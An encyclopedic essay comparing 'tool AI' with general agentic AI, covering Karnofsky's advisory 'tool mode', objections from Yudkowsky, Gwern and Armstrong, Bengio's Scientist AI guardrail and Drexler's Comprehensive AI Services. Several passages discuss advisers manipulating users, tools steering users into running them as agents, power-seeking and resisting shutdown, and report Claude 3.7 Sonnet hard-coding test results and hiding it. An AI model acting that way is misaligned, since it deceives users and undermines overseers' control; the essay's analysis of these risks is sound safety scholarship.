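# Tool AI and General AI as Two Visions of a Good Future

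## What makes an AI system a tool

Tool AI is artificial intelligence that people direct and can control. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, coined the phrase in 2012 in a critique of the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned about the dangers of advanced AI. According to the entry on LessWrong, a web forum that hosted much of the early debate, Karnofsky agreed that a general intelligence acting on its own goals would be dangerous but thought that nobody needed to build one. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which uses a great deal of data to plot a route and shows it to the driver, but does not drive the car.

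Researchers and campaigners have since used the phrase "tool AI" to describe a good future in which most of what people want from AI, such as new medicines and safer roads, comes from bounded systems under human direction. The largest AI companies are instead working towards general systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. The two visions are hard to compare because writers use "tool" in at least two senses. Some mean a system that does one kind of thing. Others, including Karnofsky, mean a system that may be good at almost everything but takes no action in the world.

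### Generality, performance and autonomy

Whether an AI system is a tool depends on how many tasks it can do, how well it does them, and whether it acts without someone's approval. Researchers call these properties generality, performance and autonomy. A narrow system handles one task or field, such as predicting the shapes of proteins, while a general system can handle a wide range of intellectual tasks, including ones its makers did not plan for. An agent chooses and carries out actions towards a goal without a person approving each step. If a person reviews or approves the output before it takes effect, engineers say there is a human in the loop.

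| System | Generality | What happens to its output |
|---|---|---|
| Route planner | Narrow | The driver sees a suggested route and decides whether to follow it |
| Protein-structure predictor | Narrow | A researcher receives a predicted shape and decides what to do with it |
| Driverless car | Narrow | The car steers and brakes without asking the passenger |
| Chatbot that only answers | General | The user reads the text and decides what to do |
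| Coding agent of 2026 | General | The agent writes and runs programs, and asks about some decisions |

A driverless car is narrow and yet acts, at speed and among pedestrians. A chatbot is general, and nothing happens until a person acts on its words. A rule that allowed only narrow systems would therefore permit the car and forbid the chatbot, while a rule against agents would do the opposite. (The physicist Anthony Aguirre has proposed forbidding only systems that score high on generality, performance and autonomy together.)

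*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) grades AI systems from 0 to 5 on autonomy, generality and "efficacy", a system's power to change its surroundings. A Waymo driverless car gets 4 for autonomy and 2 for generality, while ChatGPT-3.5, a chatbot from 2022, gets 2 for autonomy and 3 for generality. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, gets 3 for autonomy because it picks its moves without supervision, but only 1 for efficacy because it can affect only a game. ChatGPT-3.5 gets 2 for efficacy. It takes no actions, but its answers influence what people think and decide, so a system that leaves all action to humans can still cause harm.

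Developers can remove a system's passivity much more easily than its narrowness. A system is narrow because of what it has learned, so connecting AlphaGo to the internet would not enable it to book travel. Whether a general model acts depends heavily on what its developers connect it to. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out that the same underlying model can have very different profiles in different settings, and that access to tools such as a web browser can change its profile a great deal. A safety plan that relies on general systems staying passive therefore needs some way to stop people from adding such tools.

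### Grades of generality

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) sets out an influential scheme from Google DeepMind that divides systems into narrow and general. A narrow system is for a clearly scoped task or set of tasks. A general system does a wide range of non-physical tasks, which must include metacognitive ones, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help. It does not need a body, though physical skills would add to its generality.

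A two-column scheme has no obvious place for a system that works across chemistry and biology but could not learn to draft a contract. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) adds a middle column, "broad", for diverse and complex tasks in several domains. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel go further and treat generality as a matter of degree, with a null grade and five grades above it.

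| Grade | What the system can do | Examples they give |
|---|---|---|
| G.0 Null value | No task in any domain | None |
| G.1 Single speciality | One specific task, with no transfer even to closely related ones | AlphaGo |
| G.2 Task domain mastery | Closely related tasks with a common structure and type of objective | Waymo car |
| G.3 Multiple task domain mastery | Tasks in different domains that call on different abilities, such as language and logic | ChatGPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools |
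| G.4 Majority task domain mastery | Tasks in most domains of human thought | None |
| G.5 Fully general | Every human cognitive task | None |

The two schemes agree about well-known systems. Both classify AlphaGo as narrow, and ChatGPT is general in the DeepMind table and G.3 here. They can disagree about borderline systems, because a G.3 system has to work in several domains but doesn't have to be able to learn new skills. The imaginary chemistry and biology system might reach G.3 and still fail the DeepMind test for generality. Anyone who wants a law that exempts narrow systems has to choose between such tests.

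No agreed measurement settles the matter either. Morris and colleagues leave open which tasks should count and what share of them a general system must pass. They expect the share to be very high but below 100 percent, since individual people also fail at some things. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of AGI definitions, praises the scheme for making generality explicit but objects that it has no established procedure for changing the levels or the choice of tests over time. The laboratory that wrote them can therefore revise them at its discretion. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) tries to fill part of the measurement gap by listing the human cognitive abilities that a general system should match, on the grounds that existing tests miss much of human thought and provide poor comparisons with human performance.

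### Performance, AGI and superintelligence

Morris and colleagues rate a system's performance by comparing it with adults who already have the relevant skill, so a writing program is compared only with literate adults. At the lowest level, "Emerging", a system performs roughly as well as an unskilled person. A "Competent" system does at least as well as the median skilled adult. An "Expert" system reaches the 90th percentile, an "Exceptional" one reaches the 99th, and a "Superhuman" one outperforms everyone.

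High performance does not require breadth. Morris and colleagues rate AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids, as narrow but "Superhuman". They rate the ChatGPT of September 2023 as general but only "Emerging", because it wrote competent short essays but was much weaker at mathematics and factual accuracy. Their ratings describe what a system can do at its best. The image generator DALL-E 2 earned an "Expert" rating because it drew better than most people, but they thought ordinary users might get only "Competent" results because those users struggled to write good instructions.

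Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means a system that matches people across most intellectual tasks, but definitions vary. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, quotes a 1997 definition of AGI as systems usable in nearly any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed a definition in 2025 that *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) describes as the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...".

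OpenAI's charter includes autonomy in its definition of AGI, so a system that only advises could never qualify, however much it knew. Morris and colleagues leave autonomy out of their definition and say explicitly that people might build an AGI and choose not to let it act alone. Under their definition, an AGI could remain a tool.

People also disagree about whether AGI already exists. Greg Brockman of OpenAI said it did at the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, according to the newsletter Latent Space. Two months later Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI at work, called Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI or "jagged AGI" (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*). Mollick had used the second phrase before, and Willison (2025) quotes an explanation of it from April 2025, which says such systems are superhuman in enough areas to change how people live and work,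 but unreliable enough that it often takes human expertise to find out where they can be trusted.

Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best people in nearly every field. It belongs in the "Superhuman" row and the general column of the DeepMind table. AlphaFold is in the same row but the narrow column, so supporters of tool AI can welcome its superhuman performance and still oppose superintelligence.

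### Agents and approval

"Agent" has no standard definition. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) finds that even the leading companies emphasize different things. OpenAI defines agents by the result, as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic defines them by who is in control, and requires that the language model direct its own process and tool use. A program that booked flights by following a fixed script could satisfy OpenAI's wording but not Anthropic's.

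Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat autonomy as a matter of degree, graded by how much a person still has to do. At A.1, the system automates a single task and a person directly oversees the rest. At A.2, it automates several tasks, but the person must stay engaged and be ready to take over. At A.3, it does most of the work alone and needs human input for critical decisions. At A.4, it works alone in certain circumstances, with a person ready to step in, and at A.5 it needs no oversight. They consider A.5 undesirable unless the system is aligned with human aims, limited in its abilities and unable to affect much outside a contained setting.

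Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, seems to fit A.3. According to *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement for a model that runs in Codex, the agent can ask the user a question and continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer. If the user never answers, it proceeds on sensible assumptions where appropriate, but it waits for input on consequential decisions. A human is therefore in the loop for some steps, but the model does much of the selecting, so the arrangement works only as well as the model judges which decisions are consequential.

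The DeepMind scheme also has an autonomy scale, which defines "tool" more narrowly than most campaigners do. Its "AI as a Tool" level covers software that automates mundane sub-tasks while a person keeps full control, such as a search engine or a grammar checker. A language model that summarises documents on request is already a "Consultant". The higher levels are "Collaborator", "Expert" and "Agent". Oddly, Morris and colleagues give protein folding as an example of "Expert", the level at which AI drives the interaction, although a structure predictor does nothing until a researcher runs it. Their scale seems to track how much of the thinking the AI contributes, which is a poor guide to who approves its actions. But supporters of tool AI need the paper's point that greater capability makes higher autonomy possible but not compulsory, so designers can choose a lower level.

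The leading AI companies have mostly chosen to build systems that are both general and able to act. In late November 2026, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) tested recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4 Neon, on 206 tasks in eleven fields from chip design to law, and ranked Astra first. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) credits one underlying model with difficult software migrations, three working electronic devices, solutions to two open problems in black-hole physics and a formalised proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which took it 30 hours. These systems cannot yet replace a good employee in every kind of work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) gave six models real tasks from the research institute Epoch AI, and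 none met the institute's standard for its own staff. Still, they are general agents, and a future built on tools would require companies and governments to change course.

### Forecasts and scenarios

Much of the case for that change takes the form of scenarios. A scenario is a worked-out account of a possible future that planners use to test their plans. Unlike a forecast, it is not a prediction. *The Futures Toolkit* (2024), a manual for policymakers from the UK's Government Office for Science, explains that most forecasting models project past trends forward using a fixed view of how the whole system works. They become less reliable over longer periods because the system may change. The manual illustrates this with a cone. A line through the middle shows where current trends lead, and the range of plausible futures widens around it with time.

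Exploratory scenarios work forward from uncertain causes to where they could lead, while normative scenarios work backward from a desired future to what would bring it about. Foresight4Food, a network that studies the future of food systems, also counts scenarios about avoiding a particular threat as normative. This broader definition suits tool AI well because its supporters usually have both a hope and a danger in mind.

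A forecaster studying AI in hospitals might extend recent adoption figures to estimate adoption in 2035. Someone writing exploratory scenarios would describe a hospital in a world where AI had stalled and another in a world where it had overtaken doctors, then look for policies that work in both. Someone writing a normative scenario would describe a hospital where doctors use AI and keep the final say, then work backwards to the laws and training it would need, a step planners call backcasting. Planners can also use these methods in sequence. For teams that want a shared goal, the Government Office for Science recommends writing a set of four scenarios first and then describing the preferred future.

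Companies are now building general agents, but this does not refute a vision of a future built on tools, because a normative scenario, unlike a forecast, does not fail if events turn out differently. Critics of such a vision have to argue that no realistic path leads to that future, or that people would like it less than the vision implies. The toolkit gives some support to the second argument, since it warns planners against utopias and predicts that most futures will mix the appealing with the disturbing.

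## An AI that only advises: Karnofsky's proposal, the objections and Scientist AI

In 2012, Holden Karnofsky criticized the Singularity Institute, whose researchers wanted to design a "Friendly" AI, an agent with goals so well chosen that people could safely let it act. He thought they had neglected a safer option, a general AI that gives advice and leaves every action to people. The forum post *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces his argument in full.

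Karnofsky's argument starts with Google Maps, which considers several routes, scores each on factors such as distance and likely traffic, and displays the best. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings and look at another. The program has no goal that the driver's choice could help or hinder, so Karnofsky saw no reason for it to trick anyone. It might misinterpret a request and rank a bad route first, but that would be an ordinary mistake.

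### The two instruction sets

Karnofsky wrote out the difference between a tool and an agent as two sets of instructions.

| | Tool | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | Calculate which action would maximise parameter P, based on existing data D | Calculate which action would maximise parameter P, based on existing data D |
| Step 2 | Report the result clearly, with the action's likely effects and other actions that score well | Execute the action |

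For a route planner, P might be a short driving time and D the map and traffic reports. If programmers can separate calculating the best action from carrying it out, they can choose whether the program reports the action or executes it. Karnofsky claimed that most or all modern software allowed this. Watson, IBM's question-answering program, spoke its answers on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could instead display its top candidates with their scores. Karnofsky suspected, without great confidence, that intelligence always involves listing possible actions and scoring them before doing anything. If so, a programmer could leave out the code that executes the highest-scoring action and display the list instead.

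Karnofsky called this "tool mode". He had worked out the idea a year earlier in emails with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who took the Institute's concerns seriously. In them, Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) discussed a "Google Maps AGI" that would work out what the user wanted, predict the outcome of every possible action and report the action with the best outcome. Tallinn suggested that such a system would in effect be narrow, since Karnofsky doubted that it could improve its own code. Karnofsky replied that it was "not necessarily narrow" and might cure every disease or design superweapons. He agreed that this made it very dangerous in the hands of a greedy or malicious user.

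Karnofsky also distinguished his tool from an oracle AI, a system that only answers questions. The Institute's researchers usually pictured an oracle as an agent with its own goals, kept in a box so that people controlled what it could reach. Gwern Branwen, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, lists problems that the philosopher Nick Bostrom found with oracles. An oracle that aims to answer correctly might manipulate people into asking easy questions, or change the world to make it more predictable. Tallinn asked what would stop an oracle from doing damage while it worked on an extremely hard mathematical problem. Karnofsky thought this was a fair question for anyone building an oracle with goals, but he said his own program would run a fixed calculation on the data and hardware it already had.

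### Self-improvement, data collection and races for power

Many people told Karnofsky that AGI would come from a program rewriting its own code, and that this process would inevitably produce an agent. He doubted both claims. He argued that self-improving algorithms had not caused many "explosions" in software, and that a self-improvement process could stop after a set number of rounds and deliver a new tool. He also thought that software good enough to improve itself in the relevant way would probably already be good enough to use as a powerful adviser. In the emails with Tallinn, he added that the human ability to predict came from millions of years of trial and error, and that even a more intelligent system might be unable to shortcut that process.

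Others objected that collecting data is a kind of action. Karnofsky answered that a tool takes its data as fixed, apart perhaps from a few simple lookups that its makers have approved. If more data would help, it can report what to collect and why. Once experience in a given field had shown that the process worked, people could let the tool skip some reviews. This is sensible engineering, but it can also gradually turn a tool into an agent.

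Karnofsky's answer to the objection about races for power is weaker. Some people argued that developers would build agents anyway to get ahead of their rivals. He replied that a programmer reckless enough to do this would also ignore any theory of Friendliness, so the remedy was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. This reply counts against the Institute's research plan, but it doesn't show that developers would choose tools, and Karnofsky didn't say who would enforce the measures.

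### Yudkowsky's reply

In an older essay that Karnofsky quotes, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, argued that even an AI that only answers questions needs goals to decide how to think. He reasoned that it must choose what to learn and pick good answers from a vast number of possible ones. Karnofsky found the passage vague and said it did not address the comparison to ordinary software.

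In his full reply, also from 2012, Yudkowsky argued that the phrase "show people a plan" hides most of the difficulty. The Google Maps AGI would need four parts that nobody knew how to build: an understanding of what the user wants, a model of the world that predicts the effects of actions, a planner, and a way to explain the plan. Karnofsky's program checks every possible action, which is impossible for all but small problems. A real planner has to take shortcuts, so its plan depends on those shortcuts as well as on what the user asked for.

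Yudkowsky illustrated this with the Rubik's Cube, where everyone knows what each move does. Even so, researchers took 15 years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to write a program that solves any position in at most 20. He inferred that an adviser able to outdo humanity on hard problems would have to do original research and write new programs during the step that Karnofsky called a calculation.

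Users might also be unable to check the system's explanation. A chess computer's full reason for a move is a tree of billions of positions, and an AI adviser might recommend a DNA sequence as a cancer cure for reasons nobody could verify. Designers could require explanations that leave the user with accurate beliefs, but the system would then be choosing words for their effect on the user. In an example that Yudkowsky took from a reader, a patient asks for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease. The system accurately predicts that death is certain, and the patient commits suicide, which ends the disease at no cost.

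Yudkowsky also denied that software normally advises people. Computers reallocate memory and cars adjust their fuel mix without asking anyone, and people overlook such programs because they have no screen. He allowed that an adviser might be the best design, but argued that judging its safety would take the same specialists, who would need to work out exactly what is gained when a human approves a plan.

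The reply is strongest where people cannot test the advice. A laboratory can make a recommended protein and test it, but a government cannot test a plan for a whole economy before adopting it. Language models have since supported parts of both positions. A model produces text, and separate software decides whether to run a command in it, so reporting can be separated from executing, as Karnofsky expected. But developers also train these models on people's approval of their answers, which rewards flattery, so separating the two steps is not enough to make the advice honest.

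### When the best plan is to use the tool as an agent

Tallinn had pointed out to Karnofsky that it would take little work to turn an adviser into an agent. Someone could write a trivial "master" program that repeatedly queried the adviser for the best next step and carried it out. In his example, the program queried the adviser for which data to send over the internet to remove the oxygen from the atmosphere. Karnofsky broadly agreed that the extension would be easy, but he was less sure that a program limited to sending data could achieve as much as a well-funded person.

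Stuart Armstrong argues in *Tools want to become agents* that the adviser might itself recommend being run as an agent. Suppose a user asks for the best plan for reaching some goal with the resources available. The most effective resource may well be the AI, which is intelligent, fast and perhaps able to improve itself. For almost any goal, the best plan would then be to run the AI as an agent with that goal, and the more capable the AI, the better this plan would look. This need not be explicit in the plan. A complicated plan could turn the AI into an agent as a side effect, or the plan could achieve the same result by leading the user to consult the AI constantly and always follow its advice.

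A commenter objected that a tool told to make a million paperclips and stop would not create an agent that carried on making them. Armstrong replied that an instruction to suggest a plan and then stop limits how long the tool runs, but not what the plan contains. The argument depends on how widely the tool searches. Google Maps only ranks routes, so it cannot suggest creating a new version of itself. Designers of a general adviser could forbid plans that involve its own software, but they would find it much harder to recognise every plan that involves it indirectly.

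Armstrong's plan also works only if a person accepts it. In practice, developers turned language models into agents for their own reasons, without needing such advice.

### The economic argument and Amdahl's law

Gwern gives two reasons why developers would do this. One is that people mostly want things done, and advice is only a substitute. A passenger, for example, wants to arrive and doesn't particularly care about getting good directions. Waiting for a person also slows the work. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about how much speeding up one part of a process speeds up the whole, can be used to calculate the delay.

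Let *h* be the share of the decision time that human review takes, and let *s* be the factor by which everything else gets faster. Then the whole process speeds up by

1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*) / *s*).

As *s* grows without limit, this approaches 1/*h*. If review takes half the time, removing all other delay at most doubles the speed. In the worked example below, the AI and the reviewer each start by taking 30 minutes per decision.

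| AI's time | Reviewer's time | Total | Speed-up so far | Further speed-up from dropping review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 30 minutes | 60 minutes | None | 2 times |
| 15 minutes | 30 minutes | 45 minutes | 1.3 times | 3 times |
| 3 minutes | 30 minutes | 33 minutes | 1.8 times | 11 times |
| Almost none | 30 minutes | 30 minutes | 2 times | No fixed limit |

The last column matters most for Gwern's argument. As the AI gets faster, a company gains less from improving it further and more from removing the reviewer. At some point, the company may do better with a worse AI that runs without review.

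People who review an AI's suggestions may also stop improving on them. Gwern describes "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of computers. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, they chose among moves suggested by several programs. From around 2007, human errors increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square, and people now contribute mainly by preparing openings. People who mostly approve an AI's choices can also lose the skill to correct them.

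The calculation assumes that a person reviews every decision and that the AI waits during each review. A company can relax both assumptions by reviewing only the risky decisions, for example, or letting the AI do other work in the meantime. By the same law, review adds little delay when the rest of the work is slow. If a doctor spends one day checking the plan for a three-year drug trial, skipping the check saves only about 0.1% of the time. The pressure to remove people is therefore strong in financial trading but much weaker in medicine, the source of many of the benefits that supporters of tool AI hope for.

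### The argument about intelligence

Gwern's other argument is that agents will be more intelligent than tools, and so will also give better advice. It begins with a short proof that tools are a special case of agents. An agent can do everything a tool can, because it can choose to take no action except to communicate. The best agent is therefore at least as good as the best tool, and can be better when actions help.

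Gwern's stated assumptions are that the agent has enough data to learn when acting is useless, and that it looks far enough ahead for the benefits of exploring to outweigh the losses. Even then, the proof shows only that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool, so the two could be equally good. It also concerns the best possible system, whereas developers get whichever system their training produces, and an agent produced this way may not refrain from harmful actions even if it can.

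The rest of the essay explains why a tie is unlikely. A learning system improves faster if it can choose its data. An image classifier that has seen 99 photographs of dogs and one of a cat gains little from another dog, so a system that can ask for cats will learn more from the same number of pictures. Researchers call this active learning, and in simple cases it needs far less data. Suppose a material fails at some temperature between 0 and 1,000 degrees, and an engineer wants to know which to the nearest degree. Testing at random temperatures would take on the order of a thousand tests. If the engineer tests at 500 degrees, then at 250 or 750 depending on the result, and keeps halving the range, ten tests are enough. In general, the number of tests falls from roughly 1/ε to roughly log(1/ε), where ε is the error the engineer will accept.

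A network can also vary how it uses computation, by concentrating on the relevant part of an image or spending longer on a hard question than an easy one. Gwern treats all these choices as actions, and a tool in Karnofsky's sense could make most of them.

| Where the system makes choices | Example | Direct effect on the outside world |
|---|---|---|
| Within one calculation | Spending more time on a hard question | None |
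| During training | Picking the examples that will teach it most | None |
| In the design of the network | Trying out different structures | None |
| In a simulation | AlphaGo playing against itself | None |
| In the world | Running an experiment or moving a robot arm | Yes |

AlphaGo learned to play Go at a professional level by predicting human moves, then became superhuman by playing against itself, which required no action outside the game. The intelligence argument is therefore strong against a system that learns only from data people give it, but weaker against one that may choose its own actions inside a computer and must ask before acting outside it. Such a system would still be at a disadvantage in fields with no good simulation, where it would have to wait for people to run its experiments.

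### What happened in 2025 and 2026

Companies moved towards agents much as Gwern's economic argument predicts. *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, a companion page to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, says this was because users wanted agents and investors were excited about them. In January 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that the first agents might "join the workforce" that year. Microsoft devoted its 2025 developer conference to agents, and Google announced agents that learn a task after a user shows it to them once. METR, which tests AI capabilities, estimated in November 2026 that public models could complete tasks that take skilled humans up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

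OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, waits for a person's approval only on consequential decisions, so it avoids much of the delay that Amdahl's law describes. Economic pressure has therefore reduced the number of approvals, but so far it has not removed them all.

The evidence on whether acting makes a system more intelligent is harder to interpret. Claude Fable 5.2 spent 30 hours on its formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Such work involves trying a step, running a proof checker and trying again, and an adviser that had to wait for a person to run every check would have been far slower. This supports Gwern's view that acting helps a system to think. However, running a proof checker is about as harmless as an action can be, and a computer can verify the finished proof. A fair test of whether agents make better advisers would compare an agent with a pure adviser trained on a similar budget, but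 the leading companies have focused on agents instead.

The behavior of AI agents has also given some support to the fears behind Karnofsky's proposal. According to *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on programming tasks, without being asked to, by writing the expected test results directly into its code, and users reported that it sometimes hid this from them. The page attributes this to training, which rewards whatever passes the tests, so developers cannot get a docile tool just by wanting one. On this account, removing a model's ability to act would limit the damage but would not make its answers trustworthy.

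### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a University of Montreal computer scientist and 2018 Turing Award winner, has proposed an adviser called "Scientist AI", whose training is meant to solve this problem. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that two common training methods can produce unwanted goals. Imitating human text may teach a model to imitate human drives such as self-preservation, and rewarding it for results may teach it to get the reward by any means that works. Scientist AI would instead learn to explain its data, including the behaviour of the people who wrote it.

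The design has two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the data and gives each a probability. A separate inference machine answers questions by consulting all the theories in proportion to their probabilities. For a question *y* in a situation *x*, with data *D*, this means

P(*y* | *x*, *D*) = the sum over all theories *T* of P(*y* | *x*, *T*) × P(*T* | *D*).

For example, suppose that the world model contains two theories about a new chemical. One has a probability of 70 percent and implies a 1 percent chance of a dangerous reaction, while the other has a probability of 30 percent and implies a 40 percent chance. The overall chance of a dangerous reaction is then 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.4, or about 13 percent. A system that used only the more probable theory would have estimated 1 percent. The proposal keeps several theories because an unlikely one can still account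 for most of the risk. With a realistic number of theories, nobody could compute the sum exactly, so neural networks would approximate it.

Bengio and colleagues want to use Scientist AI to help scientists, to help researchers build more advanced AI safely, and to act as a guardrail for agents. As a guardrail, it would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action would cause various kinds of harm and block the action if the risk exceeded what people had decided to accept. They also argue that its predictions can be used to design experiments, so that science would not need agents trained by trial and error. Much as in Karnofsky's answer on data collection, the system would work out which experiment would be most informative, and people would decide whether to run it.

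A guardrail of this kind could review actions at machine speed, which would largely remove the limit that human review places on overall speed under Amdahl's law. But a person would no longer look at each action and would have to trust the guardrail's estimates. *AI and World Models* (2026) builds on Bengio's design to propose an "Engineer AI", which would produce safety proofs while designing a device. Methods other than AI would check the proofs once, before anyone used the device. The proofs would still depend on a model of the world, so a mistake in the model could produce a valid proof of something false.

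### What LawZero has produced

Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit organisation in Montreal, in June 2025 to develop Scientist AI. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that it started with $40 million from philanthropic donors and plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. It has since received CAN$300 million from the governments of Canada and Germany, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). LawZero's published work so far consists mainly of designs and arguments. Its research page also lists an experiment in which existing language models of 8 to 32 billion parameters could detect when researchers had disturbed their internal activity and often locate the disturbance perfectly.

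The design has become more specific. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* describes a central component called the Predictor, which receives a statement and returns the probability that it is true. For the statement "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", it might return 0.05. A chatbot instead calculates how likely each word is to come next.

To train the Predictor, LawZero wants to rewrite ordinary text so that it separates facts from claims, a process it calls contextualisation. Direct measurements, proven mathematics and the results of running code count as facts. Nearly everything else becomes a record of who said what and when. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, give the example of an internet full of claims that the Earth is flat. A model that imitates text would learn to repeat those claims, while the Predictor should learn only that many people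 make them.

The other main requirement is "consequence invariance", which means that training never rewards the Predictor for what happens after someone reads its answer. LawZero explains the danger with a footballer who has to predict the result of Brazil's World Cup match while also playing in it. The player can predict defeat and then play badly to make it happen. A Predictor rewarded for forecasts that came true in the world might also learn to bring them about, so LawZero would score it only against a fixed set of existing data.

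Before releasing an answer, the full system would use the Predictor to check it. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin, and the Predictor puts the chance at 55 percent. It then estimates the chance of harm if the system releases this figure and the chance of the same harm if the system withholds it. If these were 30 percent and 1 percent, releasing the figure would raise the odds of harm from 1:99 to 3:7, a factor of about 42. The system would return "noprediction" if that factor exceeded its limit.

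In June 2026 LawZero published a mathematical case for the design, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026). The paper defines a dangerous Predictor as one that would raise the risk of serious harm above a set limit even with the guardrail in place, and proves that training is unlikely to produce one if certain assumptions hold. The intuition is that serious harm would require the Predictor to underestimate risks across many answers in a coordinated way. Few possible Predictors do this, and nothing in the training rewards it. Accuracy and safety would then go together, because such a Predictor would also be less accurate.

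### Objections to Scientist AI

The proof depends on assumptions that only experiments can test. A neural network's mistakes are not independent, and a single flaw can affect thousands of answers. Flattery in chatbots is one example, although approval training encourages it and LawZero would avoid such training. Contextualisation is also unfinished. Bengio and colleagues specify what it must achieve but provide no complete method, and somebody will have to decide how to treat a disputed measurement or a questionable scientific paper. Their proof does not cover misuse or honest mistakes, and it measures danger by what an ideal reasoner would expect from the available evidence. If that evidence is misleading, the system could meet this standard and still cause harm.

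Self-fulfilling predictions are another unsolved problem. If a trusted system says a bank will probably fail, customers may withdraw their money and cause the failure. If it says the bank is safe, they may leave their money in and the bank may survive. Either forecast would be accurate, so the system cannot choose between them on accuracy alone. LawZero proposes asking the Predictor what would happen if it gave various answers, then choosing among the accurate ones by a rule that ignores whether the outcome is good or bad. Fornasiere and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to ensure that the Predictor judges these hypothetical cases correctly.

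Critics also doubt that the line between predictors and agents is as sharp as the proposal suggests. A program that rates chess moves is a classifier, but it becomes a chess player if someone always makes the move it rates highest. Similarly, a company could ask Scientist AI which code to install in a robot and then install it. Defenders can answer that training still makes a difference. An agent that has learned to bring about a certain outcome will change its answers if people start responding to them differently, because it then needs different answers to get the same outcome. A good predictor keeps giving its best estimate whatever people do with it, except where the estimate itself would change the result. This is a safety advantage, but it protects people only from goals the predictor might have, not from the goals of its users.

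Bengio and colleagues concede in their 2025 paper that someone could turn Scientist AI into an agent by asking it what to do to reach a goal and repeatedly feeding back the results of each action. This is nearly the same as the master program that Tallinn described to Karnofsky in 2011. The answer is also similar, as Bengio and colleagues call for security measures, technical guardrails and laws.

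LawZero's plans also allow for agents. Its first planned product is a guardrail that monitors systems such as Claude and Gemini, which would make a world full of agents safer without replacing them. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says that the organisation is researching ways to extend the Predictor into systems that act, and that the safety proof does not cover those systems.

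## Comprehensive AI Services: general ability from many bounded systems

Karnofsky and Bengio each proposed a single, very capable adviser. Eric Drexler, a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, thought that no single system needed to have general ability. His *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes a large collection of AI systems that each do a limited job and can together do any job people ask for. He called this composite system Comprehensive AI Services, or CAIS.

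Drexler was responding to a common assumption that advanced AI would arrive as one agent that rewrites its own code. In a summary also titled *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), AI safety researcher Rohin Shah described the report's core idea as looking at the path people will take to develop general intelligence. In 2019 that path consisted of separate products for translation, image recognition and search.

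### What counts as a service

A service is a task that a system performs for a person or another program. Drexler adds that services typically deliver "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times". Translation software, for example, receives a text, returns it in another language and stops.

A bounded task can still require broad knowledge. Knowledge of chemistry helps a program translate chemistry papers, and Drexler thinks the best translation program might have more knowledge of the world than any person. He also counts steering a driverless car as a service and expects some services to be agents with a fixed job. His version of tool AI therefore allows both broad knowledge and action, but avoids agents that pursue open-ended goals and modify themselves.

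Drexler thought that bounded tasks would remove the usual motive for seizing power. An agent told to increase a company's profits indefinitely has reason to gather money and computers and to prevent people from switching it off, because these help with almost any long-term goal. They don't help a translator that developers score on the quality and cost of one text. Developers who reward efficiency also penalise computation spent on other things, so he expected well-optimised components to have "no spare time to daydream about world domination". This argument doesn't address harm from the task itself. A service that developers optimise to keep people watching videos would focus on that, and Drexler lists addictive products among the risks of his model.

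He also separated learning from doing. People learn as they work, but a driverless car can send its records to a central developer, who trains a new version, tests it and distributes it to every car. With *N* cars, the developer gathers experience *N* times as fast as with one, and the training cost per car is 1/*N* of the total. The version on the road does not change as it drives, so testers can examine the same software that customers will use.

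### How services could cover every task

A comprehensive collection of services must also handle tasks that nobody foresaw, so Drexler included services that develop new ones. He treated general intelligence as the ability to acquire new abilities, and pointed out that a program can give a new ability to another program without changing itself.

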